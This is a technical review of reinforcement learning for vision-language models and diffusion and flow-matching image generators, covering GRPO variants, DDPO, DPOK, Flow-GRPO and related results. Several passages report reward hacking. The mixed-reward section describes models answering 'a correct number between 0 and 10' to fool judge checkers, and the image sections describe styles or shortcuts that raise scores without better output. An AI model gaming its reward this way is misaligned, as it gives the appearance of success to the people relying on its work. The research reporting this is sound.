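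Studies that measure perception separately disagree on whether it improves. *Perception-R1* (2025) examined 50 MathVista problems and found no significant difference in perception between the starting model and one trained only on correct answers. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the two models differed on only six problems, which split five to one. Six cases are too few for that split to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that perception stayed the same. Perception errors remained common, accounting for 72% of the 50 wrong MathVista answers that the researchers analysed.

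*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tested models on diagrams and on text descriptions containing the same information. Reinforcement learning mainly improved perception in models that had first had good supervised training on text reasoning. Without that training, it produced modest gains on both diagrams and text. This suggests that a model that already reasons well has more to gain from reading diagrams correctly.

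Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, studied three families of published models. Their measure of vision counted an answer only if the model was right with the real image and wrong with a black one. Average benchmark scores rose after supervised training and again after reinforcement learning, but the vision measure did not rise consistently. Reinforcement learning did consistently increase how much the reasoning tokens drew on the image tokens through attention, mostly in the middle and later layers. Freezing the middle or late layers during training removed most of the gains, while freezing the early layers had much less effect. Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves how the model connects visual information to its reasoning.

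Ye and colleagues also tested the skills separately. They drew pairs of coordinate plots that shared a question but had different correct answers, and counted a pair only if the model got both right. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice, so it scores zero. Training on Geometry3K with real images raised scores for reading a point marked with an arrow by 14.3 percentage points, and training with grey images raised them by 13.8. Scores for finding a point by its name changed little, rising 1.8 percentage points with real images and falling 2.8 with grey ones.

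Longer training could even make the model worse at finding named points. In two 400-step runs with real images and a trainable vision encoder, accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, but accuracy at finding the points fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. The larger model, however, improved at this task by 3.5 points in an ordinary run with real images.

### Tasks that can't be solved without looking

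To fix this, Ye and colleagues changed the training problems and kept the reward. The new problems show labelled points on a coordinate plot and ask, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. The question doesn't name the point, so the model has to find it in the plot. In one pair of plots with the same question, the lowest point is at (−1, −1) in the first and (6, −1) in the second, so the answer changes from −1 to 6. Without the image, the starting model answered the training questions correctly only 0.3% of the time.

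They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,880 such prompts with ordinary GRPO, giving half the reward for a correct answer and half for the right format. On new plots with 20 points, more than in any training plot, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and to 87.5% after 100. Training on grey images for 30 steps produced almost no gain. In a separate test of finding named points, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. The vision encoder stayed frozen, so the language model had learned to make better use of the same image tokens.

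In another version, each prompt contained the real image and a caption from which the model could work out the answer. The model earned nearly the full reward in training, but when tested on the image alone, it gained only 12.0 points after 30 steps, compared with 32.3 for training without captions. Including an image in the prompt is therefore not enough to teach a model to read images well if it has an easier way to earn the reward.

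Training on only these artificial problems lowered accuracy on a broad set of ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. A mixture of one-third artificial and two-thirds ordinary problems avoided this loss, with 51.9% accuracy, and kept more than 80% of the gain on the plots. It isn't yet known whether the method works equally well for photographs, because it's much harder to make sure that a question about a photograph can't be answered from general knowledge. Kimi K2.5's developers kept only science and mathematics problems that require the image, after finding that the model sometimes answered without using it.

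Models can also be rewarded directly for perception, though the benefit seems to depend on the test. *VTPerception-R1* (2025) combined rewards for visual details, details in the text, and consistency between the description, the reasoning and the answer. Leaving out the visual reward lowered the score by 2.01 points on AI2D, a benchmark of diagrams, and by 1.21 on MMMU, but raised it by 1.60 on MathVista.

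### Mixing rewards for many tasks

A general model has to learn all these tasks, and one bad checker can spoil training on the others because every task updates the same weights. The GLM developers show a run in which the checker for mathematics and science was well tuned but those for some other visual questions were not. On questions about several images, the model found shortcuts that repeatedly exploited flaws in the checker, so the reward rose without a matching improvement in the answers. After step 150, the mathematics and science reward stopped growing, and benchmark scores in those subjects fell sharply.

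In pilot experiments, judge models accepted some simple shortcuts from the model as correct answers. It answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and a question about relativity with a velocity very close to the speed of light. In response, the developers wrote a separate checker for each kind of task. They recommend testing each checker on the answers a model is likely to give. They also made the model mark its final answer with special tokens, because a language model often failed to extract the right part of a long response.

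*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied such errors under controlled conditions, using text arithmetic. The researchers altered a perfect checker so that it systematically accepted certain wrong answers or rejected certain right ones. Depending on the pattern of errors, training slowed, levelled off at a lower score or collapsed. A checker's overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will harm training.

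Even sound rewards can interfere with one another when an answer receives several. Researchers usually add the rewards before computing the GRPO advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this can give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. If the first answer fails both checks and the second passes only the format check, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both cases, so the second answer gets no more credit for passing both checks than for passing one.

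GDPO computes a separate advantage for each reward and adds them, which gives −1 and +1 in the first group and −2 and +2 in the second, before a final step rescales the advantages over the whole batch. It still gives no signal when every answer in a group passes exactly one of the two checks, because the two advantages cancel. GDPO did better than GRPO in text-only tests on tool use, mathematics and programming. Removing the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, also separates the two groups in the example, but the model trained this way in the tool-use experiment failed to learn the format.

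*BalCapRL* (2026) applies the same analysis to image captions, whose scores are continuous. If accuracy and completeness have equal weights, GRPO gives a caption that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for completeness the same advantage as one with the scores reversed. This can be reasonable, because equal weights imply that the developer values the two captions equally. Calculating a separate advantage for each reward is more clearly useful when one reward varies much more than another and would otherwise dominate the sum.

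Liu, Dong and colleagues found that the policy often concentrates on the easiest reward even when developers give a harder one a larger weight. They got better results by giving the easy reward only when the answer had reached a set score on the hard one. The GLM developers recommend teaching the answer format in supervised training first, because frequent format errors could make reinforcement learning unstable.

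*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (Adams, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) analyzes GRPO mathematically when K rewards are added together. Its bound on the training error contains a noise term proportional to K/G, where G is the number of answers in a group, which would mean that more rewards require larger groups. But the analysis assumes that noise grows with K, so the theorem doesn't establish that adding rewards slows training.

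Training on one kind of task can also improve performance on others. The GLM developers trained several copies of the 9-billion-parameter model on one kind of task each, and another copy on all four. Training on mathematics and science also made the model better at locating objects and using on-screen interfaces, and training on interfaces improved performance on every kind of task they tested. The copy trained on all four beat every single-task copy at mathematics and science, at reading charts and text in images, and at answering general visual questions, but not at locating objects or using interfaces.

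According to the *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), Xiaomi improved performance on nearly all tasks by training on a mixture of them, but struggled to match the results of separate runs on each. The developers suspect answer length is one reason, since training on reasoning makes answers longer and training on counting or locating objects makes them shorter. Keye-VL-2.0's developers trained separate specialists for mathematics, counting, reading text and locating objects, all from the same checkpoint. Kimi K2.5's developers divided training by ability instead, so the same specialist learned reasoning from both text and images.

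### Models that draw with tokens

Some multimodal models also produce images as tokens. A separate network, the *image tokeniser*, learns to turn a picture into a grid of codes from a fixed list and to turn the grid back into a picture. In Janus-Pro, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, an image of 384 × 384 pixels becomes a grid of 24 × 24 codes, or 576 tokens, each chosen from a list of 16,384. The model generates these codes one after another, as it does words.

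The language-model update applies directly to image tokens, because the network computes a probability for each one just as it does for text. For each prompt, the model samples several token sequences, the tokeniser decodes them into pictures, and an image scorer or detector gives each picture a reward. GRPO then makes the tokens of the better pictures more likely. Sampling the tokens already provides the randomness that a flow-matching model lacks.

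T2I-R1, released in May 2025, trains Janus-Pro, which can write text as well as draw, to write a short plan for a picture and then draw it from the prompt and the plan. If the prompt asks for the flower best known from the country whose capital is Amsterdam, the plan can name tulips and describe their colour and setting. The reward depends only on the finished picture, and the resulting advantage applies to every token of both the plan and the picture. A plan is therefore reinforced when it leads to better pictures than the other plans in the group, and even a sensible plan loses probability if the model draws it badly.

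The reward combines a scorer trained on human preferences, an object detector, a model that answers questions about pictures, and a model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge, the trained model scored 0.54, compared with 0.35 for Janus-Pro-7B. On T2I-CompBench, which tests combinations of objects, colours and positions, the score rose by an average of 13 percentage points. Many of the training prompts came from T2I-CompBench's own training set, so the WISE result is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new kinds of prompts.

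AR-GRPO, from August 2025, uses no written plan. It applies GRPO to LlamaGen, a model that only generates images, and combines rewards for image quality, realism and agreement with the prompt. Training improved scores for images generated from text prompts and from category labels such as "goldfish". These gains are mostly in automatic scores, some of which come from the same kinds of model that supplied the reward. Later experiments on Janus-Pro showed that such rewards can rise while the pictures get worse.

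## Treating the removal of noise as a series of decisions

The policy gradient needs the log-probability of each output. A language model provides it exactly, but for a diffusion model the probability of a finished image $x_0$ given a prompt c is

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,dx_{1:T},$$

where $x_T$ is the starting noise and the step number t counts down from T to 0. Each factor in the product is easy to compute, but nobody can evaluate the integral over all the possible intermediate images for a real network, so the policy gradient has nothing to act on.

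### Training on the best images

The first workaround avoided reinforcement learning. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated about 27,500 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from simple prompts such as "two green dogs on the table". People marked each image as good or bad, approving 70% of the images for prompts about colour but only 34% for prompts about counting. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then trained the generator on its own images, weighting each image by its predicted reward. They also kept training on ordinary captioned pictures, which made the results look more natural. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of nine raters judged the new model's images a better match to the prompt than the original's, though image quality fell slightly.

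Black and colleagues call the general method *reward-weighted regression*. It uses the loss from the diffusion model's original training. The algorithm adds noise to a generated image, the network predicts the average of the possible cleaner images, and the squared error of that prediction counts more if the image had a high reward. A common choice of weight is

$$w(x_0,c)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\big(r(x_0,c)/\tau\big),$$

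where τ sets how strongly the weights favour the best images. With τ = 1, three images with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. A cruder version keeps only the images above a threshold and weights them equally.

If the network were learning from exact log-probabilities, these weights would approximately maximise the reward while limiting the KL divergence from the model that generated the images. But the denoising loss comes from a *variational bound*, a computable quantity that never exceeds the true log-probability. Raising the bound usually raises the log-probability too, but by an unknown amount, so Black and colleagues describe the method as a very approximate way to maximise reward. Like rejection-sampling fine-tuning of language models, the method also learns little from bad outputs.

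### Each step as a decision

Black and colleagues' own method, *denoising diffusion policy optimization* (DDPO), replaces the probability of the image with the probabilities of the steps that produced it. The comparison with a language model is close:

| | Language model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and tokens so far | Prompt, step number and current noisy image |
| Action | Next token | Next, less noisy image |
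| Chance of the action | One probability per token | Bell curve around the predicted image |
| Reward | After the last token | After the last step |

The chosen image becomes part of the next state, and every step before the last receives zero reward. Fan and Lee had derived the same kind of gradient earlier in 2023, but their reward came from a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones.

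Since each step draws from a bell curve with a known spread $\sigma_t$ around the network's prediction $\mu_\theta$, its log-likelihood is exact:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}.$$

Adding these up gives the log-likelihood of the whole path from noise to image, apart from the starting noise, which doesn't depend on the weights. The average reward over finished images equals the average reward over paths, so the gradient can use paths and never touch the integral. The first of DDPO's two estimators is

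$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right].$$

If the final image scores above average, the update moves the prediction at every step towards the image sampled at that step, and if it scores below average, the update moves the prediction away from that image.

This estimator allows one update per batch. The second allows several and, like PPO, uses a probability ratio to correct for the change in the policy:

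$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}\nabla\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right].$$

Take a single step for an "image" of one number, with a standard deviation of 1. The old policy's mean was 0 and it drew the value 1. An update has since moved the mean to 0.1. The ratio is

$$\frac{e^{-(1-0.1)^2/2}}{e^{-(1-0)^2/2}}=e^{0.095}\approx1.10,$$

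so the value drawn is now about 10% more likely. If the finished image had an advantage of 0.5, the gradient for the mean was (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5 before the update. Afterwards it is 1.10 × (1 − 0.1) × 0.5, or about 0.49.

DDPO clips the ratio as PPO does, but to within 0.0001 of 1. In the example, the step would stop contributing once the mean had moved by about 0.0001. Each training round used 256 images, each made in 50 steps, and the second estimator made four updates per round. Black and colleagues turned rewards into advantages using a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt.

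They also had to account for *classifier-free guidance*, which most image generators use to follow prompts more closely. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. At the guidance weight of 5 used in these experiments, the sampler takes five times the first prediction minus four times the second. With reward-weighted regression, performance deteriorated rapidly after the first round when the researchers trained only the prediction with the prompt, and training the combined prediction fixed this.

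### Animals, file sizes and bicycles

All the main experiments started from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two rewards were based on each picture's file size after JPEG compression, with the names of 398 animals as prompts. Rewarding small files led the model to remove backgrounds and smooth the animals, while rewarding large files led it to add fine noise and sharp edges, which are hard to compress. A third reward was the score from the LAION aesthetic predictor, with 45 common animals as prompts. Training on this score turned naturalistic pictures into artistic drawings, probably because the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork.

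For the same number of scored images, DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression on all three tasks, and the estimator with the ratio did slightly better than the one without. The comparison could have been unfair to reward-weighted regression, which collected 10,000 images before each round of updates and so learned from older samples. Black and colleagues therefore tried shorter rounds. Shortening them improved results up to a point and then made them worse, and no round length matched DDPO's final reward.

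The fourth reward measured how well a picture matched its prompt. The vision-language model LLaVA described each picture in answer to the question "what is happening in this image?", and a text-similarity measure called BERTScore compared the description with the prompt. The prompts combined the 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The pictures matched their prompts much better as training progressed.

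The base model had never succeeded on some of these prompts, including "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues argue that training on such a prompt alone would probably not have helped, because the model would have had no successful samples to learn from. The other prompts presumably taught it how to put an animal on a bicycle, which helped with the dolphin. They report no run on the dolphin prompt alone, so the argument rests on the base model's failure rate. The training also carried over to animals outside the training list, to new activities such as taking an exam and, to a lesser degree, to everyday objects.

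Nearly all the pictures drifted towards a cartoon style, although the reward wasn't designed to favour one. Animals doing household chores may have appeared mostly as cartoons in the original training data, or LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, the cartoon style raised the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

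### Adding a KL penalty

DDPO had no KL penalty, and Black and colleagues guarded against over-optimisation by choosing, by eye, the last checkpoint before the pictures deteriorated. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, used the same series of decisions but added the penalty. The divergence between the two models' finished images is as hard to compute as the images' probabilities, so they penalised an upper bound:

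$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0|c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0|c)\big)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right].$$

Moving the mean by 0.1 in the one-number example adds 0.1²/2 = 0.005 to the penalty, and doing so at each of 50 steps adds 0.25. The bound can be too strict, because two models may produce the same pictures by different paths, and the sum also penalizes the difference in paths.

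Most of the DPOK experiments trained a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each prompt, with ImageReward as the reward. Fan and colleagues compared DPOK with KL-regularised reward-weighted training on four prompts, giving each method 20,000 images per prompt. Eight raters preferred DPOK's images both for matching the prompt and for quality. The reward-weighted method often over-saturated colours. Without its KL penalty, DPOK did the same for "a green colored rabbit" and also produced unnatural shapes, while the full method kept both ImageReward and a separate aesthetic score high.

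Training could also correct an association the model had learned from web data. Given the prompt "Four roses", the original model tended to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. After training on ImageReward, it drew flowers, and the average score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Larger sets of prompts were harder and required more training time and tuning. The score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 MS-COCO prompts and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 DrawBench prompts, with almost no change in the aesthetic score.

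Black and colleagues trained a single DDPO model on DPOK's four test prompts, without a KL penalty, and got better scores than DPOK on all four. This doesn't show that the penalty is useless, because they took DPOK's scores from its paper and used different settings, and ImageReward supplied both the training reward and one of the two test scores. In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained DDPO on aesthetic scores for longer, and it began to produce similar images regardless of the prompt.

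A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to what the original model learned, including its faults. *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning* (Gao, Zha and Zhou, 2025) tested DDPO and DPOK on points arranged in a two-dimensional spiral. DDPO's points strayed too far from the spiral. The paper's own method stays close to the real data instead of a pretrained model. DPOK did about as well as that method when the pretrained model was good, but much worse when it was poor.

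### From hundreds of prompts to more than a million

A useful image generator has to handle far more than a few hundred prompts. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 on about 1.5 million prompts from real users, with ImageReward as the reward. They couldn't keep a running average reward for each prompt, so they compared each reward with the average of its batch. To save compute, they updated the model on five randomly chosen steps out of 50. To limit over-optimisation, they mixed in the original denoising loss on ordinary pictures. Training converged in about 12 hours on 128 GPUs. Raters preferred the trained model's pictures to the original model's 80.3% of the time, and also preferred them to pictures from four other reward-training methods.

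The same paper also used rewards based on things other than human preference. For pictures of two objects, the reward was an object detector's average confidence that each was present. On objects absent from the training prompts, this score rose from 0.102 to 0.231. Another reward measured how evenly a group of 16 pictures for one prompt covered four categories of skin tone. This reward was the negative of the distance between the observed proportions and 25% each. The distance is 0 when each category has four pictures and 0.87 when all 16 fall in one.

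Improving one property could damage another, as the researchers' comparison shows:

| Reward used in training | ImageReward (higher is better) | Object detection (higher is better) | Skin-tone imbalance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Object detection | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin-tone balance | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
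| All three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Training for human preference made skin tones less varied, and training for varied skin tones lowered the preference score below that of the untrained model. Training with all three rewards kept most of the gain from each.

Deng and colleagues, at Google, had less success with DDPO at scale. On 45 animal prompts, it raised the HPSv2 score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.286 to 0.340. On more than 100,000 prompts, the score fell from 0.269 to 0.246, and some pictures were meaningless noise. They attribute the failure to the baseline that DDPO used. With 512 prompts in each of 1,000 rounds, each prompt came up only about five times, too few for a reliable average, so DDPO used the average over all prompts instead. If pictures for an easy prompt score around 0.30 and those for a hard one around 0.24, even a poor picture for the easy prompt gets a positive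 advantage against a shared average of 0.27. When Deng and colleagues removed the per-prompt averages from the 45-prompt run, it became unstable too.

Their replacement, *Proximal Reward Difference Prediction* (PRDP), compares two pictures for the same prompt. As in DPO, the uncomputable total Z(c) cancels in the difference. The loss is

$$L=\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(\bar x^a|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\bar x^a|c)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\bar x^b|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\bar x^b|c)}-\frac{r^a-r^b}{\beta}\right)^2,$$

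where $\bar x^a$ and $\bar x^b$ are the two complete paths from noise to picture. If the rewards differ by 0.02 and β is 0.01, the target is 2, so the odds of the better path against the worse one should become e², or about 7.4, times what they were in the reference model. With this loss and a clipping rule, the score on the large prompt set rose to 0.318, and on unseen prompts from Pick-a-Pic it rose from 0.267 to 0.305.

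Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues succeeded with policy gradients on many more prompts without using per-prompt averages, so these results don't prove that the method fails without them. The larger batches or added denoising loss in their work may have kept training stable. PRDP also generated eight pictures per prompt in each round, while DDPO generated about one, so some of PRDP's advantage may come from comparing pictures made from the same prompt rather than from the new loss. GRPO makes the same kind of comparison by using a group average.

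### The cost of following every step

A better baseline leaves other problems unsolved. Shekhar and Zhang (2025) point out in *ROCM* that a diffusion model typically takes 20 to 50 steps to make a picture but receives a reward only for the last one. All the steps share that reward, just as the tokens of an answer share one in GRPO. Generating the pictures is also slow, and the algorithms are sensitive to their settings.

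To use the step likelihoods, the system must also store the intermediate images and use a sampler that adds noise at each step. Without noise, $\sigma_t$ is zero and the likelihood formula is undefined, so the system cannot use many of the fastest samplers.

Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, question whether exact step likelihoods are worth using. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they compared these likelihoods with an estimate based on the variational bound, which uses only the finished picture. The estimate worked better with several policy-gradient losses, and the choice of likelihood mattered much more than the choice of loss. Their best version reached 95% on GenEval in 90 GPU-hours, 4.6 times as efficiently as Flow-GRPO, which uses step likelihoods.

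This weakens the original explanation for why DDPO outperforms reward-weighted regression, which also relies on the bound. The approximation may have hurt reward-weighted regression less than the weighting did, because the weighting trains a model to imitate its good images but never to avoid its bad ones.

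## Group-relative training of flow-matching image models

DDPO and DPOK rely on the noise that a diffusion sampler adds at every step. Most newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev (an open model from Black Forest Labs), are flow-matching models, which normally follow a fixed path from the starting noise. Training therefore has no alternative steps to compare and no step likelihood to adjust. In principle, one could compute a probability density by tracking how the velocity field expands or contracts the space around a path, but this takes a lot of computation for a large network.

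In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues solved both problems by changing the sampler used in training. This change does not alter the network or, in theory, the distribution of its images.

### From a fixed path to a random one

The usual sampler follows an *ordinary differential equation* (ODE), dx = v dt, with time running from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (the image). Across all possible starting noises, the samples at time t have a density $p_t$. Adding random noise during sampling would spread the samples out, and the network would soon receive noisy images unlike any in its training. The new sampler therefore also needs a correction term that pulls the samples back together by exactly enough to keep their density at $p_t$.

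Kicks of strength σ change the density at the rate $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla^2 p$. A drift of $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla\log p$, which pushes points towards denser regions, changes it at the rate $-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla\cdot(p\,\nabla\log p)$. Since $p\,\nabla\log p=\nabla p$, the two effects cancel. The result is a *stochastic differential equation* (SDE) with the same distribution as the ODE at every time:

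$$dx=\Big[v-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t(x)\Big]dt+\sigma\,dw,$$

where dw is the random kick. (The minus sign still means a drift towards denser regions, because dt is negative when time runs down.)

The gradient of log p is unknown for most models, but a flow-matching model provides it for free. Its noisy images are mixtures, $x=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, and its velocity estimates $x_1-x_0$, so $x+(1-t)v$ is an estimate of the noise $x_1$. Call this estimate $\hat x_1$. Then $\nabla\log p_t(x)=-\hat x_1/t$, and a step of size h becomes

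$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\Big[v+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat x_1\Big]+\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\varepsilon,$$

with ε drawn from a standard bell curve. In words, the sampler removes a little more noise than the ODE would and then adds some fresh noise.

For an "image" of one number with x = 0.6 and v = 0.8 at t = 0.5, an ODE step of 0.1 always leads to 0.52. The SDE instead draws the next value at random, using a noise estimate of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0. With σ = 0.7, the draw has mean 0.6 − 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.49) = 0.471 and standard deviation 0.7 × √0.1 ≈ 0.22. Because both are known, DDPO's formula for the probability ratio applies directly.

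Liu and colleagues set $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, which makes the added noise strongest early in sampling. With a = 0.7, σ falls from 2.1 at t = 0.9 to 0.23 at t = 0.1.

The ODE and SDE distributions match exactly only with infinitely small steps and a perfect velocity estimate. Liu and colleagues saw no difference between ODE and SDE images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 40 steps, but at 10 steps the SDE images had shifted colours and blurred details.

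### Flow-GRPO's update

For each prompt, the model makes 24 pictures, and GRPO's usual formula turns their rewards into advantages. Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes and, in a smaller group of four pictures, the pictures show 4, 3, 3 and 1 giraffes. The counting reward gives them 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, and their advantages are +1.15, +0.23, +0.23 and −1.61. Every step on the path to a picture receives that picture's advantage. The rest works as it does in a language model, with steps in place of tokens and the probability ratio clipped in the same way.

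The KL penalty has a closed form, because at each step the policy and the reference model draw from bell curves with the same spread and different centres:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\right)^2\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2.$$

The penalty is therefore a weighted squared difference between two network outputs for the same noisy image. In the one-number example the weight is 0.16, so a velocity difference of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 0.0016. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.04 for the two checkable goals and 0.01 for human preference. Without the penalty, the training rewards rose just as high, but the images lost quality or variety, as a later section describes.

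Generating images takes much of the time in online training, so Liu and colleagues used only 10 steps per image during training and kept the usual 40 for use after training. Training reached the same reward more than four times as fast. The 10-step images are visibly worse, but GRPO only requires comparing images within a group. Using 5 steps gave no consistent further gain and sometimes slowed training.

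The noise level a controls how much the images in a group differ. In the text-rendering experiments, training was slow at a = 0.1 and faster at 0.7, but raising a to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Still higher noise ruined the images, so every reward was zero and the model learned nothing.

### What Flow-GRPO achieved

Training used 24 GPUs and changed only a small set of added weights, by a method called LoRA, at a resolution of 512 pixels. The overall GenEval score of 0.95 put the trained model ahead of GPT-4o, at 0.84. The gains differ a lot between skills:

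| GenEval skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Right colour on the right object | 0.52 | 0.86 |

These figures measure how well the model learned the task it practised. GenEval's own scripts generated the training prompts, excluding those in the test set, and the same detection software supplied both the reward and the final score. Tests that differ more from the training data are more informative. When Liu and colleagues trained on 60 classes of object and tested on 20 others, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. In the earlier test with five or six objects, counting carried over only in part.

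Results were more mixed on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relationships. The score for left-right and above-below relationships rose from 0.29 to 0.54, and number accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68. The texture score fell from 0.73 to 0.72, and the score for relationships that don't involve position barely changed.

The gain in text rendering described earlier came from training on 20,000 prompts for signs and was measured on 1,000 others. Using PickScore as the reward raised the average PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31.

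Liu and colleagues also compared update rules using groups of the same size. Flow-GRPO beat reward-weighted regression, supervised training on the best picture in each group, and DPO on the best and worst pictures, including online versions that refreshed the generating model every 40 steps. Online DPO came second. Reward-weighted regression did not improve as training went on, matching what Black and colleagues had found for older diffusion models.

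### DanceGRPO

Also in May 2025, *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presented nearly the same idea. It too replaces the ODE with an SDE that has the same distributions, and compares images within a group. It covers diffusion models as well as flow-matching ones, and videos as well as still images.

DanceGRPO differs from Flow-GRPO in several ways. It starts all samples for a prompt from the same noise, because different starting noise led to reward hacking and unstable training in video generation. It has no KL penalty by default, since leaving it out made little difference in experiments. Each update skips a random 40% of the steps. When there are several reward models, DanceGRPO computes a separate advantage for each and adds them up, as GDPO later did for language models.

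On Stable Diffusion 1.4, group-relative training with HPS-v2.1 as the reward raised the HPS score from 0.239 to 0.365. DDPO reached 0.297 and an online version of DPO reached 0.241. ReFL came closest, at 0.357, but it requires a differentiable reward model. On FLUX, the same reward raised the HPS score from 0.304 to 0.372, but it lowered GenEval from 0.659 to 0.561 and made the images look unnatural and oily. Adding CLIP's text-image similarity as a second reward raised the HPS score less, to 0.343, but increased GenEval to 0.687.

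An automatic motion-quality score for HunyuanVideo, Tencent's video generator, rose from 1.37 to 3.85, but the same scorer supplied the reward. Human artists' preference for the trained models' outputs in image, text-to-video and image-to-video generation is better evidence of a real improvement.

### One score for every step

In both methods, all the steps behind a picture share one advantage. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, point out that this can reward mistakes. If an early step gives an object the wrong colour and a later step corrects it, the good final score reinforces both steps. The researchers scored the picture that each path was heading towards at every step. In one example, the scores of two paths for the same prompt dipped sharply at different points, then recovered to nearly equal final values of about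 0.90. A shared advantage treats these two paths almost identically and reinforces even the steps that caused the dips.

The steps also affect different features of the image, with early steps settling the layout and late steps settling textures and edges. Natural images have most of their energy in broad shapes, while noise is equally strong at every level of detail, so broad shapes emerge from the noise first. In *TempFlow-GRPO*, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how much each step matters by adding noise at only that step and keeping the rest of the path deterministic. Across 200 prompts with 24 images each, PickScores varied most when the noise was added in the first three steps and hardly varied when it was added near the end.

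Flow-GRPO's update gives late denoising steps more weight than early ones. He et al. show that, for steps of equal size, a step's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$. This factor is 0.33 early in denoising, at t = 0.9, and 3 near the end, at t = 0.1, so a late step that sharpens an edge counts nine times as much as an early step that places an object.

### Scoring each step

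The most direct repair is to give each step its own reward. A reward model trained on finished pictures can't judge a noisy one, but the ODE offers a way round this, because it leads from any noisy image to exactly one finished picture. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, complete the picture from every point on a path and score the results. A step's reward is the change in that score:

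$$\Delta R_t=R_{t-1}-R_t.$$

If the pictures completed from four successive points on a path score 0.60, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.90, the three steps between those points receive rewards of +0.15, −0.05 and +0.20. The rewards add up to the total improvement of 0.30, but the middle step now has a negative reward because it lowered the score. The advantage measures each step's gain relative to the gains of other paths at the same step.

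With the same settings, DenseGRPO scored higher than Flow-GRPO on GenEval (0.97 against 0.95), text rendering (0.95 against 0.92) and PickScore (24.64 against 23.31). The first two scores leave little room for improvement, so the PickScore result is more informative. However, DenseGRPO scored slightly lower than Flow-GRPO on DeQA, a separate measure of image quality, in all three tasks. The largest drop was on GenEval, from 4.01 to 3.83.

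The completed pictures have to be good enough to score. When Deng and colleagues completed them in a single step, training did worse than Flow-GRPO. Completing them in full took 19 GPU-hours per 20 training steps, compared with 11 for single-step completion, but gave better results for the same compute.

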